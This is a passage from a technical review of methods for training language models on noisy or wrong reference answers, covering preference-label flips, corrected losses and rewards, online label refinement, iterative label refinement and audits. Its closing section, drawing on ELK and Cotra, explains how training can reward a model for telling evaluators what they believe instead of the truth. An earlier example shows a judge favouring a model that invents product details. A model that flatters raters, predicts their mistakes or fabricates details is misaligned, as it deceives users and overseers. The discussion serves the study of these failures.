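|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 59.0 | 59.7 | 60.2 | 60.4 |
| Third | 58.6 | 59.6 | 59.8 | 60.4 |
| Fourth | 58.6 | 58.8 | 59.2 | 59.5 |

Relabelling added between 0.2 and 1.0 points per round, always less than the noise added. These benchmarks may understate its value, since most of them are multiple-choice tests and relabelling is meant to improve written responses. In a direct comparison of responses from the last round, GPT-4o-mini preferred DNPO's 57.5% of the time and SPIN's 28.1%. But GPT-4o-mini also chose the training labels, so the result partly reflects how well DNPO's training matched that model's preferences.

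In one of the paper's examples, a product listing mentions a bottle of wine in a stylish wooden box, and the user asks for a description of the box. The SPIN model replies that it doesn't have the details. The DNPO model gives the box's measurements and describes its hinged lid and felt lining, none of which appear in the listing. The paper presents this as a case where DNPO does better. If the judge often prefers invented details to a reply that the details are missing, relabelling will correct some pairs with undesirable references but also wrongly reverse some pairs with good ones.

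### Random flips and noise-corrected losses

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how the share of reversed pairs affects DPO. They trained T5 models with 770 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts and to reply in dialogues. A larger model, treated as the true judge of quality, labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers corrupted a chosen share of the labels. They then used the larger model to compare the trained model with the model before DPO.

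Below a label noise rate of 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the trained model's win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model won more than half of the comparisons at 45% noise, but fewer than half at 50%, where the labels carried no information.

The DPO gradient helps explain this shape. When margins are near zero, a flipped label produces a gradient as large as a correct label's but in the opposite direction. With a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, the average gradient is therefore $1-2\varepsilon$ times its size with clean labels, the same factor that applied to randomly reversed rewards in GRPO. At 30% noise, 40% of the gradient remains, which may be enough to bring the policy most of the way to where clean labels would take it, but at 45% noise only 10% remains.

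Gao and colleagues also tried to repair the damage. Stronger regularisation did not help and sometimes made the results worse. Keeping only pairs with a clear difference in quality helped when the errors fell mainly on pairs of similar quality, even though the best threshold discarded over half the data. It did not help with purely random flips, which affect all pairs equally. The filter is hard to reproduce in practice because it relied on the true judge's scores.

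Gao and colleagues collected noise rates from earlier work, mostly between 20% and 40%, including 19% to 37% for crowdworkers on one dialogue benchmark. More recent figures fall in a similar range but measure different things. DNPO's 30% comes from comparing stored responses with a model's, while Ghafouri and colleagues found in 2026 that annotators contradicted their own scores 19.9% of the time.

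Gao and colleagues flipped pairs in no consistent direction, so the errors partly cancelled. SPIN's errors all favour the stored response, so if the dataset tends to be evasive where the model would be helpful, the reversed pairs reinforce each other. Gao and colleagues' curve therefore does not show that SPIN can safely tolerate 30% reversed pairs.

#### The corrected loss

If flips are random and their rate is known, a change to the loss can remove their effect on average. Write the ordinary DPO loss as $\ell(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$. Reversing a label changes it to $\ell(-m)$. The corrected loss, often called robust DPO, is

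$$\hat\ell(m)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

To check it, suppose the true label would give a loss of $\ell(m)$. The dataset contains that label with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the reversed one with probability $\varepsilon$. The expected corrected loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat\ell(m)+\varepsilon\,\hat\ell(-m)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\ell(m)=\ell(m)$$

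because the terms in $\ell(-m)$ cancel and $(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2=1-2\varepsilon$. The corrected loss is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over random flips equals the loss on clean labels. The same formula works when different groups of pairs have different flip rates, as long as each rate is known and below one half.

The correction also changes which pairs pull hardest. The weight on a pair becomes

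$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.2$, this weight is 1.21 at a margin of −2 and 0.45 at +2, so the ratio between them falls from about 7 to less than 3. In the earlier example, the mislabelled fifth of the pairs would carry 40% of the total weight instead of 65%.

The correction has drawbacks. The weight never falls to zero, so the loss rewards larger margins without limit, and long training can push the policy too far. Dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ also magnifies chance variation, by a factor of 1.7 at 20% noise and 10 at 45%. Because the weight is always positive, each pair still pulls the policy toward the response labelled as chosen. Errors cancel only across many pairs, so the correction cannot help SPIN, which always labels the stored response as chosen.

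Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, use a more cautious loss that does not require a known flip rate. Their model writes two responses to each prompt and labels the pair itself, according to which response has gained more probability since before preference training. Some of these labels will be wrong. For the pairs in which the model has the least confidence, the loss becomes

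$$(1-\alpha)\,\ell(m)+\alpha\,\ell(-m)$$

where $\alpha$ is a small number. This is called label smoothing. It adds the reversed loss where the unbiased version subtracts it, so it limits how large a margin the policy can profitably reach. At $\alpha=0.2$ the pull toward the chosen response stops at a margin of about 1.4 and reverses beyond it.

Kim and colleagues judge confidence in a preference label by the margin that a more strongly trained version of the model would give between the two responses. They estimate this margin by extrapolating from the reference policy through the current one. Ordinary DPO puts the most weight on pairs whose labels contradict the model's own ranking, while their method treats the contradiction as a sign that the label is wrong and softens the label. With human-style labels for only 3.3% of the UltraFeedback dataset, the full method raised a 7-billion-parameter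 Mistral model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instructions judged by GPT-4, from 7.58% to 15.39%. However, the method may also discount correct labels that contradict the model's ranking.

#### When the better response is still bad

None of these losses can fix the Austria pair, because its label is correct. The unbiased loss reproduces what DPO would learn from clean labels, and under a clean label the hedging response would still be preferred to the echo. With a flip rate of zero, the corrected loss is the DPO loss.

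The harm such a pair does depends on what the policy already writes. Suppose the policy has three possible responses to the Austria question: useful advice, hedging and echoing. In this simple case, a DPO step raises the score of the hedging response, lowers that of the echo by the same amount and leaves the score of the useful advice unchanged. The table shows how two policies change if an update triples the relative weight of hedging and divides that of echoing by three. All figures are percentages.

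| Response | Policy A before | Policy A after | Policy B before | Policy B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful advice | 60 | 43 | 60 | 69 |
| Hedging (chosen) | 25 | 54 | 5 | 17 |
| Echoing (rejected) | 15 | 4 | 35 | 13 |

Policy B often echoed the user, so training on the pair removes a common fault and makes useful advice more likely. Policy A rarely echoed the user, so the same training makes hedging more likely, mostly by making useful advice less likely. A real model generalises between similar responses, which makes the effects harder to predict. Still, the example suggests why a pair that once improved a weak model can damage a stronger one, even though its label is correct. The remedy is a better response, which iterative label refinement tries to supply.

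### Using the reference as a starting point

Some methods depend less on the reference being the best available response. *Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2023) introduced one called PIT, which trains a model to read a prompt and an existing response and write a better one. Its reward model compares two responses and estimates how much better the first is than the second. A response that only matches the existing one receives no reward, or even a slight penalty, so the model is trained to improve on the existing response rather than copy it.

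The reward model learns from ordinary preference pairs, each with a preferred response $w$ and a rejected response $l$. It learns that replacing $l$ with $w$ is an improvement, that replacing either with itself is neutral, and that replacing $w$ with $l$ makes things worse. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model trains first on responses from the dataset and then on responses from a policy that has already had preference training. Both stages were necessary. A model that skipped the first stage improved the policy's responses about as often as it made them worse (28.9% against 28.7%).

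Wang and colleagues also compared the policy's responses with the preferred responses in each dataset, using GPT-4 as the judge. The policy won 72% of comparisons and lost 17% on HH-RLHF, and won 74% and lost 9% on a set of Reddit summaries. On a third dataset, whose preferred responses came from a larger model, it won 29% and lost 52%. Each comparison used 128 examples, but the differences are large. SPIN would have ranked most pairs wrongly on the first two datasets and most correctly on the third.

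PIT improved on the policy's responses in all three datasets. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4 preferred the new response 55% of the time and the original 27%. But PIT still depends on the preferred responses, because its training begins with SFT that teaches the model to write the preferred response after reading the rejected one. The reward model also learns any bias that the annotators share, so if they tended to favour flattery, PIT would treat more flattery as an improvement.

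Wang and colleagues' results also give reason for caution about model judges. The researchers compared PIT with a method that asks the model to criticise and revise its own work. Human raters preferred PIT's responses by 47% to 24%, but GPT-4 slightly preferred the other method's. The researchers attribute this to GPT-4's bias toward long, detailed responses, even when some of the details have little to do with the question. GPT-4o-mini may have had a similar bias when it relabelled pairs for DNPO.

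#### Improving the model's own responses

*Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Dong et al., 2024) introduces SynPO, which uses references to train a response improver. The improver reads a prompt and the model's response, and learns to produce the reference, which GPT-4 Turbo wrote. It then rewrites the model's responses to 50,000 new prompts per round that have no references. In each preference pair, the rewritten response is the chosen one and a response from the initial model is the rejected one. A small scoring model removes pairs without a clear difference in quality.

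This filter partly protects against bad references, because a rewrite that copies an undesirable habit may fail to beat the initial model's response. The protection weakens as the model improves, because a rewrite can still beat the initial model's response while being worse than the current model's own. The protection also depends on the scorer. A Mistral model trained with a weak scorer fell from 34.7% to 31.1% on GSM8K over four rounds, while a Llama model trained with a stronger one rose from 51.9% to 55.7%. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the scorers.

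They also tested simpler ways of using the 18,000 references. The table gives Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, in per cent.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None on these references | 5.4 |
| Reference chosen, model's response rejected | 11.6 |
| SFT on the references | 20.1 |
| SFT, then reference chosen and model's response rejected | 24.6 |
| SynPO, first round | 10.6 |
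| SynPO, fourth round | 32.1 |

Using the reference as the chosen response, as SPIN does, worked worse than training the model to copy it, although these references were much better than the model's responses. Good references are evidently not enough, since the loss can fall just because the rejected response becomes less likely. The same pairing did help after SFT, when the model's responses were closer to the references. SynPO's advantage over the simpler methods appeared only in later rounds, after it had used many more prompts, so the table does not show that its way of using references is better in itself.

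*SGPO* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2025) keeps the chosen response closer to what the model already writes. It trains a single model both to respond and to improve responses. GPT-4 Turbo supplies examples of improved responses for this training. Its instructions label the reference as high quality and the model's response as low quality, and require a revision that stays close to the model's response and is no better than the reference. The trained model then revises its own responses using the reference, and DPO trains it to prefer the revisions to the originals.

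GPT-4 Turbo preferred its own revisions to the model's original responses 87% of the time and to the reference responses about half the time. On AlpacaEval 2.0, SGPO's length-adjusted win rate was up to 16 points higher than ordinary DPO's with Qwen2.5-7B and up to 6 points higher with Llama-3-8B.

SGPO changes the size of each step more than its direction. Its instructions assume that the reference is better than the model's own response. If the model had written useful advice about Austria and the reference was evasive, the improver would have learned to make the advice slightly more evasive, and DPO would favour the revised version. Since the revision keeps most of the original, a single bad reference should do less damage than in SPIN, but a dataset full of them would still train the model toward undesirable responses.

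### Rewards for similarity to the reference

Rewarding a policy for resembling the reference keeps it closer to the reference than any of these methods. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used BLEU, an old measure from machine translation, as the reward in GRPO. BLEU counts how many of a response's sequences of one to four words also occur in the reference, and penalises responses that are shorter than the reference. An exact copy scores highest, so a better response earns less unless it uses the same words.

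BLEU often agrees with people when the references are good. Chang and colleagues took about 900 pairs of responses that users had compared and checked which one BLEU scored higher. With one reference from a strong model, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, BLEU agreed with the user over 72% of the time, compared with 76.7% for a reward model with 8 billion parameters. With references from a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, BLEU agreed only 60.9% of the time, which is worse than always picking the longer response (65.1%). Even a good reference can be a poor standard of comparison if its form is unusual. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro gave only 69.5% agreement, probably because they were several times longer than the responses.

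Training with this reward worked about as well as the alternatives. The table gives average scores on four instruction-following benchmarks with a language model as judge.

| Model | Before training | SFT | BLEU reward | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

Random rewards, which had improved a Qwen model's mathematics scores, added only one point for Qwen2.5-7B on these benchmarks and lowered the smaller Qwen model's score by more than four. The gains from BLEU must therefore come from the references. It is less clear how much the quality of the references matters in training. When Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on references from different models, the correlation between a reference model's agreement with people and the trained model's score was 0.34.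 With only a handful of reference models, this could easily be chance, though they call it moderately strong.

Their way of selecting prompts could also concentrate undesirable references. They trained on the 5,000 prompts out of 50,000 for which the untrained model's responses had the lowest BLEU scores. Like other difficulty filters, this selects prompts with odd references as well as hard prompts. One UltraChat prompt asks for a review of a new item of clothing, and the stored response is "I am incapable of purchasing clothes or reviewing them." Almost any real review would score close to zero against this reference, so the prompt would look very hard. GRPO would then favour whichever review shared the most words with the refusal, and that review would get a full-sized advantage even if all the scores were tiny.

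Using several references reduces each one's influence, because BLEU takes the best match for each word sequence across all of them. Agreement with people rose to 74.2% with five references, and a model trained on five did better than most of those trained on one. This helps if one reference is a refusal and the other four are real reviews, but not if all five share a fault such as padding or flattery, because imitating that fault would increase the policy's reward.

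## Correcting the reward or replacing the reference

If a developer knows how often a verifier makes mistakes, a simple change to the rewards can compensate for them on average. The idea is the same as in the corrected DPO loss. Let $\rho^+$ be the probability that the verifier rewards a wrong response and $\rho^-$ the probability that it rejects a right one, so that Youden's $J$ is $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. If a response's true reward is $r^*$ (1 if it is right, 0 if it is wrong), the reward $\tilde r$ that it actually receives has the average

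$$\mathbb E[\tilde r]=\rho^+ + J\,r^*$$

Subtracting $\rho^+$ and dividing by $J$ gives a corrected reward whose average is exactly $r^*$:

$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-\rho^+}{J}$$

Cai, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, call this the backward correction.

If a verifier rewards 10% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of right ones, then $J=0.7$. An accepted response gets a corrected reward of $0.9/0.7$, or about 1.29, and a rejected one gets $-0.1/0.7$, or about −0.14. A right response gets 1.29 in 80% of cases and −0.14 in the rest, which averages 1. A wrong response gets 1.29 in 10% of cases and −0.14 in the rest, which averages 0. The corrected rewards vary more widely as $J$ approaches zero. If the error rates are 40% and 50% instead, an accepted response gets 6 and a rejected one gets −4, so a few wrong verdicts can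 hide the difference between right and wrong responses.

### Making the correction work in GRPO

Ordinary GRPO cancels this correction, which subtracts one constant from every reward and divides by another, because GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proposes either using Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, or keeping GRPO but dividing by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be if the verifier made no errors.

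Cai and colleagues also propose a forward correction, which weights each response's term in the gradient and needs only the false negative rate. In the example, the weights could be +0.2 for accepted responses and −0.8 for rejected ones. A right response has an average weight of $0.8\times0.2-0.2\times0.8=0$, and a wrong one has $0.1\times0.2-0.9\times0.8=-0.7$. On average, training leaves right responses alone and makes wrong ones less likely. The false positive rate affects only how strongly training discourages wrong responses.

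A small language model can estimate the false negative rate during training by rechecking about a tenth of the rejected responses. Gupta and Joshi report that when a checker rejected correct answers because of their format, this method scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction. With real verifiers, the two corrections added 1.2 to 2.8 points.

El Mansouri and colleagues first flipped rewards at random with known probabilities. The table shows some of their results with Dr. GRPO, in per cent.

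| Model and test | $\rho^+$, $\rho^-$ | No errors | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 0.1, 0.2 | 74.3 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 0.4, 0.5 | 74.3 | 48.4 | 56.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 0.1, 0.2 | 65.7 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 0.1, 0.2 | 52.2 | 39.5 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 0.3, 0.4 | 52.2 | 24.9 | 31.6 |

The correction always helped, but for Qwen3-4B it recovered less than half of the loss. The researchers then replaced the answer key with off-the-shelf reward models, whose error rates they had to estimate. This raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points on GSM8K and by 0.1 to 1.5 points on a set of programming problems. The estimates came from a fifth of the training problems, half with the right answer and half with one they had corrupted. The method therefore needs some references known to be right.

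El Mansouri and colleagues use one pair of error rates for all questions. Under Dr. GRPO, the correction then only divides every advantage by $J$. Multiplying the learning rate by $1/J$ and the weight of the KL penalty by $J$ would have the same effect. This can help, because verifier errors shrink the reward signal while the KL penalty stays the same. The corrected Llama model did better than the one trained without errors, which removing the bias could not achieve by itself. The researchers suggest that the correction acts as regularisation, but the larger updates may simply have suited this model.

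### Why an average error rate cannot find a wrong reference

Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on mathematics problems with 50% wrong labels and supplied the true error rates, which a developer would not normally know. The correction did not consistently improve on GRPO. Four other variants, which change how GRPO samples, clips or normalises, did no better. None of the five methods gained more than 2 points on every test, and all remained 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with clean labels. On the BIRD items with human errors, models trained with the forward correction were 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than models trained on corrected items. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, did significantly worse with the forward correction than with plain GRPO.

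The balloon problem, whose key is wrongly 9, shows why. Suppose that 10% of a dataset's keys are wrong and that two thirds of the wrong responses to those questions match the key. Over the whole dataset, the verifier rejects 10% of right responses and accepts about 7% of wrong ones, so $J$ is 0.83. The table shows the corrected rewards for the balloon problem, first with these average rates and then with the rates for this question alone.

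| Final answer | True reward | Corrected with average rates | Corrected with this question's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | −0.08 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 1.12 | −0.5 |
| 14 | 0 | −0.08 | 1 |

With the average rates, the corrected rewards are right on average over the dataset but wrong on this question. The gap between the rewards for 9 and 6 grows from 1 to 1.2, so the correction pushes the policy slightly harder toward 9. The correction divides every advantage by the same positive number, which cannot reverse an update that points the wrong way.

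Using the question's own rates would reverse it, because $J$ is about −0.67 here and dividing by a negative number changes the sign. But El Mansouri and colleagues' theory requires a positive $J$. A developer could also learn these rates only by finding out that 6 is the right answer, and then it would be simpler to change the key.

### Online Label Refinement

Yang and colleagues, who distinguished active from inactive wrong references, instead try to replace the wrong references during training. Their method, Online Label Refinement (OLR), relies on their observation that a policy's most common answers can become more reliable than a bad answer key. It works as follows:

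1. The policy trains on the original references for the first few epochs (passes through the data). Five epochs generally worked best.
2. In every epoch, the program records the most common answer to each question and its pass rate, which is the share of rollouts that gave it.
3. It fits a straight line to the pass rates recorded so far. The slope has to exceed a threshold, for which 0.05 per epoch generally worked best.
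4. It checks that the current majority answer is also the one that has most often been the majority so far.
5. If the answer passes both tests, it replaces the reference when the verifier computes rewards. Otherwise the original reference stays in use.

Suppose that 6 is the majority answer to the balloon problem in each of the first five epochs, given by 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6 of the eight rollouts. The slope of its share is about 0.09 per epoch, so OLR replaces the stored 9 with 6. The rollouts ending in 6 then get positive advantages instead of negative ones.

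The slope test excludes answers that the policy already gives reliably. If seven of eight rollouts had ended in 6 from the start, the slope would be about zero and the key would remain 9. The one rollout ending in 9 would keep getting an advantage of +2.65.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 DAPO-Math problems, varying the share of wrong reference answers. The table gives average percentage accuracy on six mathematics tests. The untrained model scored 24.8%.

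| Wrong references | Inactive, GRPO | Inactive, with OLR | Active, GRPO | Active, with OLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

OLR helped in every row, and also on three tests of general knowledge and science, by 0.7 to 8.1 points. The gain varies irregularly. With active references, it was 5.8 points at 10%, 1.7 at 30% and 6.4 at 50%, which suggests that chance differences between runs account for a few points. In a larger experiment with 4,000 problems, half of them with wrong references, OLR added 3.6 points with active references and 5.6 with inactive ones.

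When 50% of the references were wrong, training without references worked about as well as training with them. TTRL, which treats the majority answer as correct for every question, scored 36.9. OLR did better than either because it replaces a reference only when the majority answer looks reliable. Keeping the examples with the lowest loss, a standard remedy from image classification, lowered the score to 18.1 with active references. In reinforcement learning, a low loss often means that every rollout got the same reward, so the policy learns little from these examples.

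In the training run with 50% active references, OLR selected over 40% of the questions for replacement. The majority answer was correct on more than 90% of those questions, compared with less than 70% of the questions OLR did not select. Removing either the slope test or the consistency test lowered the accuracy of the selected answers by about 20 points.

Replacing references with a majority answer that is right 90% of the time is a great improvement when half the references are wrong, but most datasets start with fewer errors. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 references are wrong and that OLR replaces the references for 400 questions with the majority answer. If those questions are typical, 20 of their references are wrong to begin with. After the replacement, 20 are wrong if the majority is right 95% of the time, and 40 if it is right 90% of the time. Yang and colleagues did not test datasets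 with less than 10% wrong references, and at 10% the gain with inactive references was only 0.4 points.

### When the majority is wrong

OLR assumes that the right answer is more common than any wrong one. Under this assumption, Yang and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong replacement shrinks quickly as the number of rollouts grows. But if a policy answers 9 to the balloon problem 60% of the time and 6, the right answer, 30% of the time, more rollouts make 9 more likely to win the vote.

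A wrong answer can pass both of OLR's tests when the policy is learning a bad habit, such as leaving out DISTINCT in SQL. The policy repeats the mistake more and more often, so its majority answer is stable and its pass rate rises, just as they would if it were learning the right answer. OLR then keeps a reference that contains the same mistake, or replaces a correct reference with the mistake.

The most vulnerable questions are those with a correct reference answer that the policy never produces. Such a question has no effect on training with its original reference. If the policy's usual mistake replaces that reference, most rollouts earn a reward and GRPO reinforces the mistake.

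The experiments with active references did not test this severely, because their wrong references kept changing. With a fixed answer key, the policy could learn to answer 9 before OLR starts replacing any references.

*DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a software framework for training with few or unreliable labels, describes a stricter version. It tracks the pass rates of the majority answer and the current reference, and replaces the reference only if the majority answer is reliable in absolute terms and leads by a set margin. The program makes these changes between training rounds and records them so that a person can check them. The margin protects a correct reference that the policy reaches fairly often, but not one that it never reaches, because that reference's pass rate is zero and almost any majority answer will lead by more than the margin.

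The largest gains in the noisy-label results of *DE-Venus* are the same as those in the original study of OLR, so the results provide no separate evidence that the stricter rule works better. *DE-Venus* also uses the framework to filter unreliable grading criteria for a medical assistant, dropping the 28% of examples whose reward had not risen between the first two epochs. The resulting model scored slightly below one trained on all the data (102.7 against 104.6, where the untrained model is 100), so a stagnant or falling reward was apparently not a good sign of harmful criteria.

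#### Evidence from majority-vote training

Methods that use only majority answers rely on the policy to keep generating its own reference answers, and they can work well for a while. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, majority-vote training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%. At the start of training, only 37% of the majority labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose that a policy never solves a problem, that two of eight rollouts agree on one wrong answer, and that the other six all give different ones. The label is wrong, but six of the eight rewards are correct, because those six rollouts are also wrong and receive 0.

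The 92% figure overstates how safe the rewards are. In this example, the two undeserved rewards each produce an advantage of +1.73, while the six deserved zeros each produce only −0.58. The update therefore raises the probability of one wrong answer relative to the others, which makes it more likely to win the next vote again.

Longer runs show this feedback. In one, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. Another study, which pooled three models, found that after training they could no longer solve 21.6% of the problems and could solve only 0.7% new ones, even though accuracy on a single attempt stayed level or rose. In a third study, all the self-generated rewards eventually led to collapse on large training sets, by about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings.

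OLR should be less prone to collapse than these methods because it keeps the original references for the first few epochs and for every question that fails its tests. The size of this advantage depends on how many of the remaining references are right.

A small amount of outside checking also helps. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that accepts a majority answer only if the proof checker Lean can verify it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 over nine tests, compared with 35.56 when trained with the true answers. In another study, using correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse, but only when the researchers chose the problems carefully rather than at random.

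A business test in *DE-Venus* had a similar result. The task was to assign credit limits, with 500 labelled examples and 1,000 unlabelled ones. Scores were scaled so that training on the labelled examples alone scored 100. Adding majority-vote labels for the unlabelled examples lowered the score to 97. Two methods that used the labelled examples to judge which majority answers were trustworthy scored 111 and 114.

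### Iterative label refinement

A majority vote is of no use where responses have no final answer to count, as in giving advice. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, use comparisons instead. Their method, iterative label refinement (ILR), improves the references for SFT in rounds:

1. The program splits the dataset in half and trains one model on each half.
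2. Each model writes new responses to the prompts in the half it was not trained on, so that it can't just repeat an error it has memorised.
3. A judge compares each new response with the stored one.
4. The new response replaces the stored one if the judge prefers it. At most 15% of the references change in a round, starting with those where the judge is most confident.
5. A fresh copy of the original model trains on the updated dataset.

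DNPO's relabelling also compares stored and generated responses, but it only determines which of the two DPO should favour, whereas ILR changes the text that the model copies. ILR could fix the Austria example if one of the models wrote useful advice and the judge preferred it to the hedging reply.

#### Comparison with DPO

To imitate unreliable human supervision, Ye and colleagues had a small model write the references and judge the comparisons for a larger model. They tested grade-school mathematics, SQL queries from BIRD, and a mixture of general instructions and unsafe requests. SFT on the flawed references produced models more accurate than the small model but much less accurate than models trained on correct references. Further training with DPO on the small model's comparisons improved these models little or not at all, and sometimes made them worse. ILR used the same kind of comparisons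 and outperformed DPO in all four settings.

The researchers attribute DPO's failure to a trade-off in choosing $\beta$, which controls how closely the policy stays to its starting point. A small $\beta$ let the policy learn the judge's mistakes, while a large one kept it too close to its starting point to unlearn the errors it had copied during SFT. ILR avoids this trade-off because each round starts again from the original model. DPO improved the model when the judge was always right, so its failure depended on the quality of the comparisons.

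The judge is essential to ILR. Replacing the same share of references with new responses without comparing the two made the model worse, even though the new responses should have been better on average.

Ye and colleagues argue that the references improve as long as the judge picks the better response more than half the time. The threshold actually depends on how good the references already are. Let $a$ be the share of prompts where only the new response is right, and $b$ the share where only the stored one is right. If the judge picks the right response with probability $c$ and the program makes every change the judge prefers, the share of correct references changes by

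$$c\,a-(1-c)\,b$$

This is positive only if $c$ exceeds $b/(a+b)$. Suppose that the new responses are right 70% of the time, independently of the stored ones. If half of the stored references are right, then $a=0.35$ and $b=0.15$, and the judge has to be right more than 30% of the time. If 90% are right, then $a=0.07$ and $b=0.27$, and the judge has to be right more than 79% of the time. As with OLR, a dataset that starts out better is harder to improve.

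#### Time-limited human judges

Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with human workers, who had one or two minutes to write a response to each of 1,000 instructions and 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison. One worker, asked to explain the concept of a random forest, described an unmapped forest in nature. Another worker replaced this with the model's description of the machine learning method. In both rounds, workers comparing the responses preferred the model's with at least moderate confidence more than 20% of the time. ILR improved the model in each round, while DPO either improved it slowly or levelled off early, depending on $\beta$.

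These workers were capable but short of time, and the researchers think the comparisons were still fairly easy for them. ILR would be less reliable if the judges had a consistent bias. If they preferred flattering or padded responses, each round would add more such responses to the references, and later models would learn to imitate them.

### Auditing the references

Of the remedies Gupta and Joshi review, only re-verifying the reference answers worked against wrong ones. The table compares auditing with the automatic methods.

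| Method | What it needs | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward correction | Error rates, usually from a set with trusted answers | Building that set | Which references are wrong |
| OLR | A policy whose common answers are mostly right | Almost no extra computing time | Mistakes the policy makes consistently |
| ILR | A judge who can recognise the better response | A comparison per proposal and three training runs per round | Faults that the judge likes or overlooks |
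| Audit by a stronger model | A model that is more reliable than the references | At least one query per question | Errors that the model shares with the references |
| Audit by people | Experts who can solve the task | Expert time for every question | Errors that the experts overlook |

An audit doesn't depend on the policy being right, so it can catch mistakes that OLR would reinforce. It can also find faults in the question itself, which no replacement answer will fix. But when a model wrote the reference, a stronger model used to audit it may repeat the error if it was trained on similar data. Human review is slow and can leave errors behind. Zhai and colleagues reviewed and corrected Humanity's Last Exam, but a later check of 182 problems from their version found that about 8% of the official answers were still wrong.

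A cautious audit can remove doubtful questions instead of correcting them. A developer who wants right labels could drop every question on which a stronger model disagrees with the reference. This loses some good questions, probably including many of the hardest, but it can't turn a right reference into a wrong one. Zhu and Kang did the reverse to build their set of wrong labels. They dropped any label that matched an answer from GPT-5 Pro, because a mistaken match would only make the set smaller.

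OLR's two tests could also guide an audit. In the earlier example, with 5% of references wrong and a majority that is right 95% of the time, the majority would disagree with the reference on about 40 of the 400 selected questions. The reference would be wrong in roughly half of these cases and the majority in the rest. Replacing all 40 references automatically would therefore introduce about as many errors as it removed, but an expert who checked them could correct about 20 references after reading 4% of the dataset. The other 30 wrong references, on questions that OLR did not select, would remain.

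## Effects on honesty and wider behaviour

Even a careful audit leaves some wrong reference answers in a dataset. These most directly reduce a model's accuracy, but they could also make the model less honest, because training rewards it for matching the reference answer, whether or not that answer is true.

### Predicting the answer key

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 reference answers are wrong, and that the errors follow patterns a model can learn. A model that always answers truthfully matches 95% of the reference answers, while one that predicts the reference answers, errors included, matches all of them. Training therefore favours the second model on the 50 questions where the two differ. If that model has learned to write whatever the annotators would have written, it will repeat their false beliefs on new questions too, even when it could have given the right answer.

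*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a version of this problem that arises even when the answer key has no errors. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what its cameras will show. People watch the videos and judge whether the diamond is safe. Developers use these judgements to train a reporter, a component that answers the same question from the system's internal state. The reporter could learn to report what the system has inferred about the diamond, or to predict what a person watching the video would conclude. If the people are always right, both reporters fit the training data perfectly. They differ when someone tampers with a camera, because the second reporter will answer that the diamond is safe whenever the video looks fine. If people misjudged some of the training videos, the second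 reporter fits the data better than the first.

Asking a model whether it is honest would not show whether it is. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes an imagined conversation in which the model answers yes because the questioner is most likely to believe that answer.

Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* applied similar reasoning in 2022 to a future model trained with human feedback on a wide range of tasks. Human raters sometimes prefer a pleasing falsehood to an unwelcome truth, so a model that does whatever earns the best rating will outscore one that is always honest. Cotra assumes that the model can understand how its training works and that developers take only the obvious precautions.

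The comparison between 95% and 100% also assumes that the errors are predictable. In the table, the 50 wrong keys all contain the same error and belong to a group of questions that the model can recognise. One such group might be the BIRD questions where leaving out DISTINCT changes the result.

| Size of the group containing the 50 wrong keys | Keys matched by always answering truthfully | Keys matched by repeating the error throughout the group |
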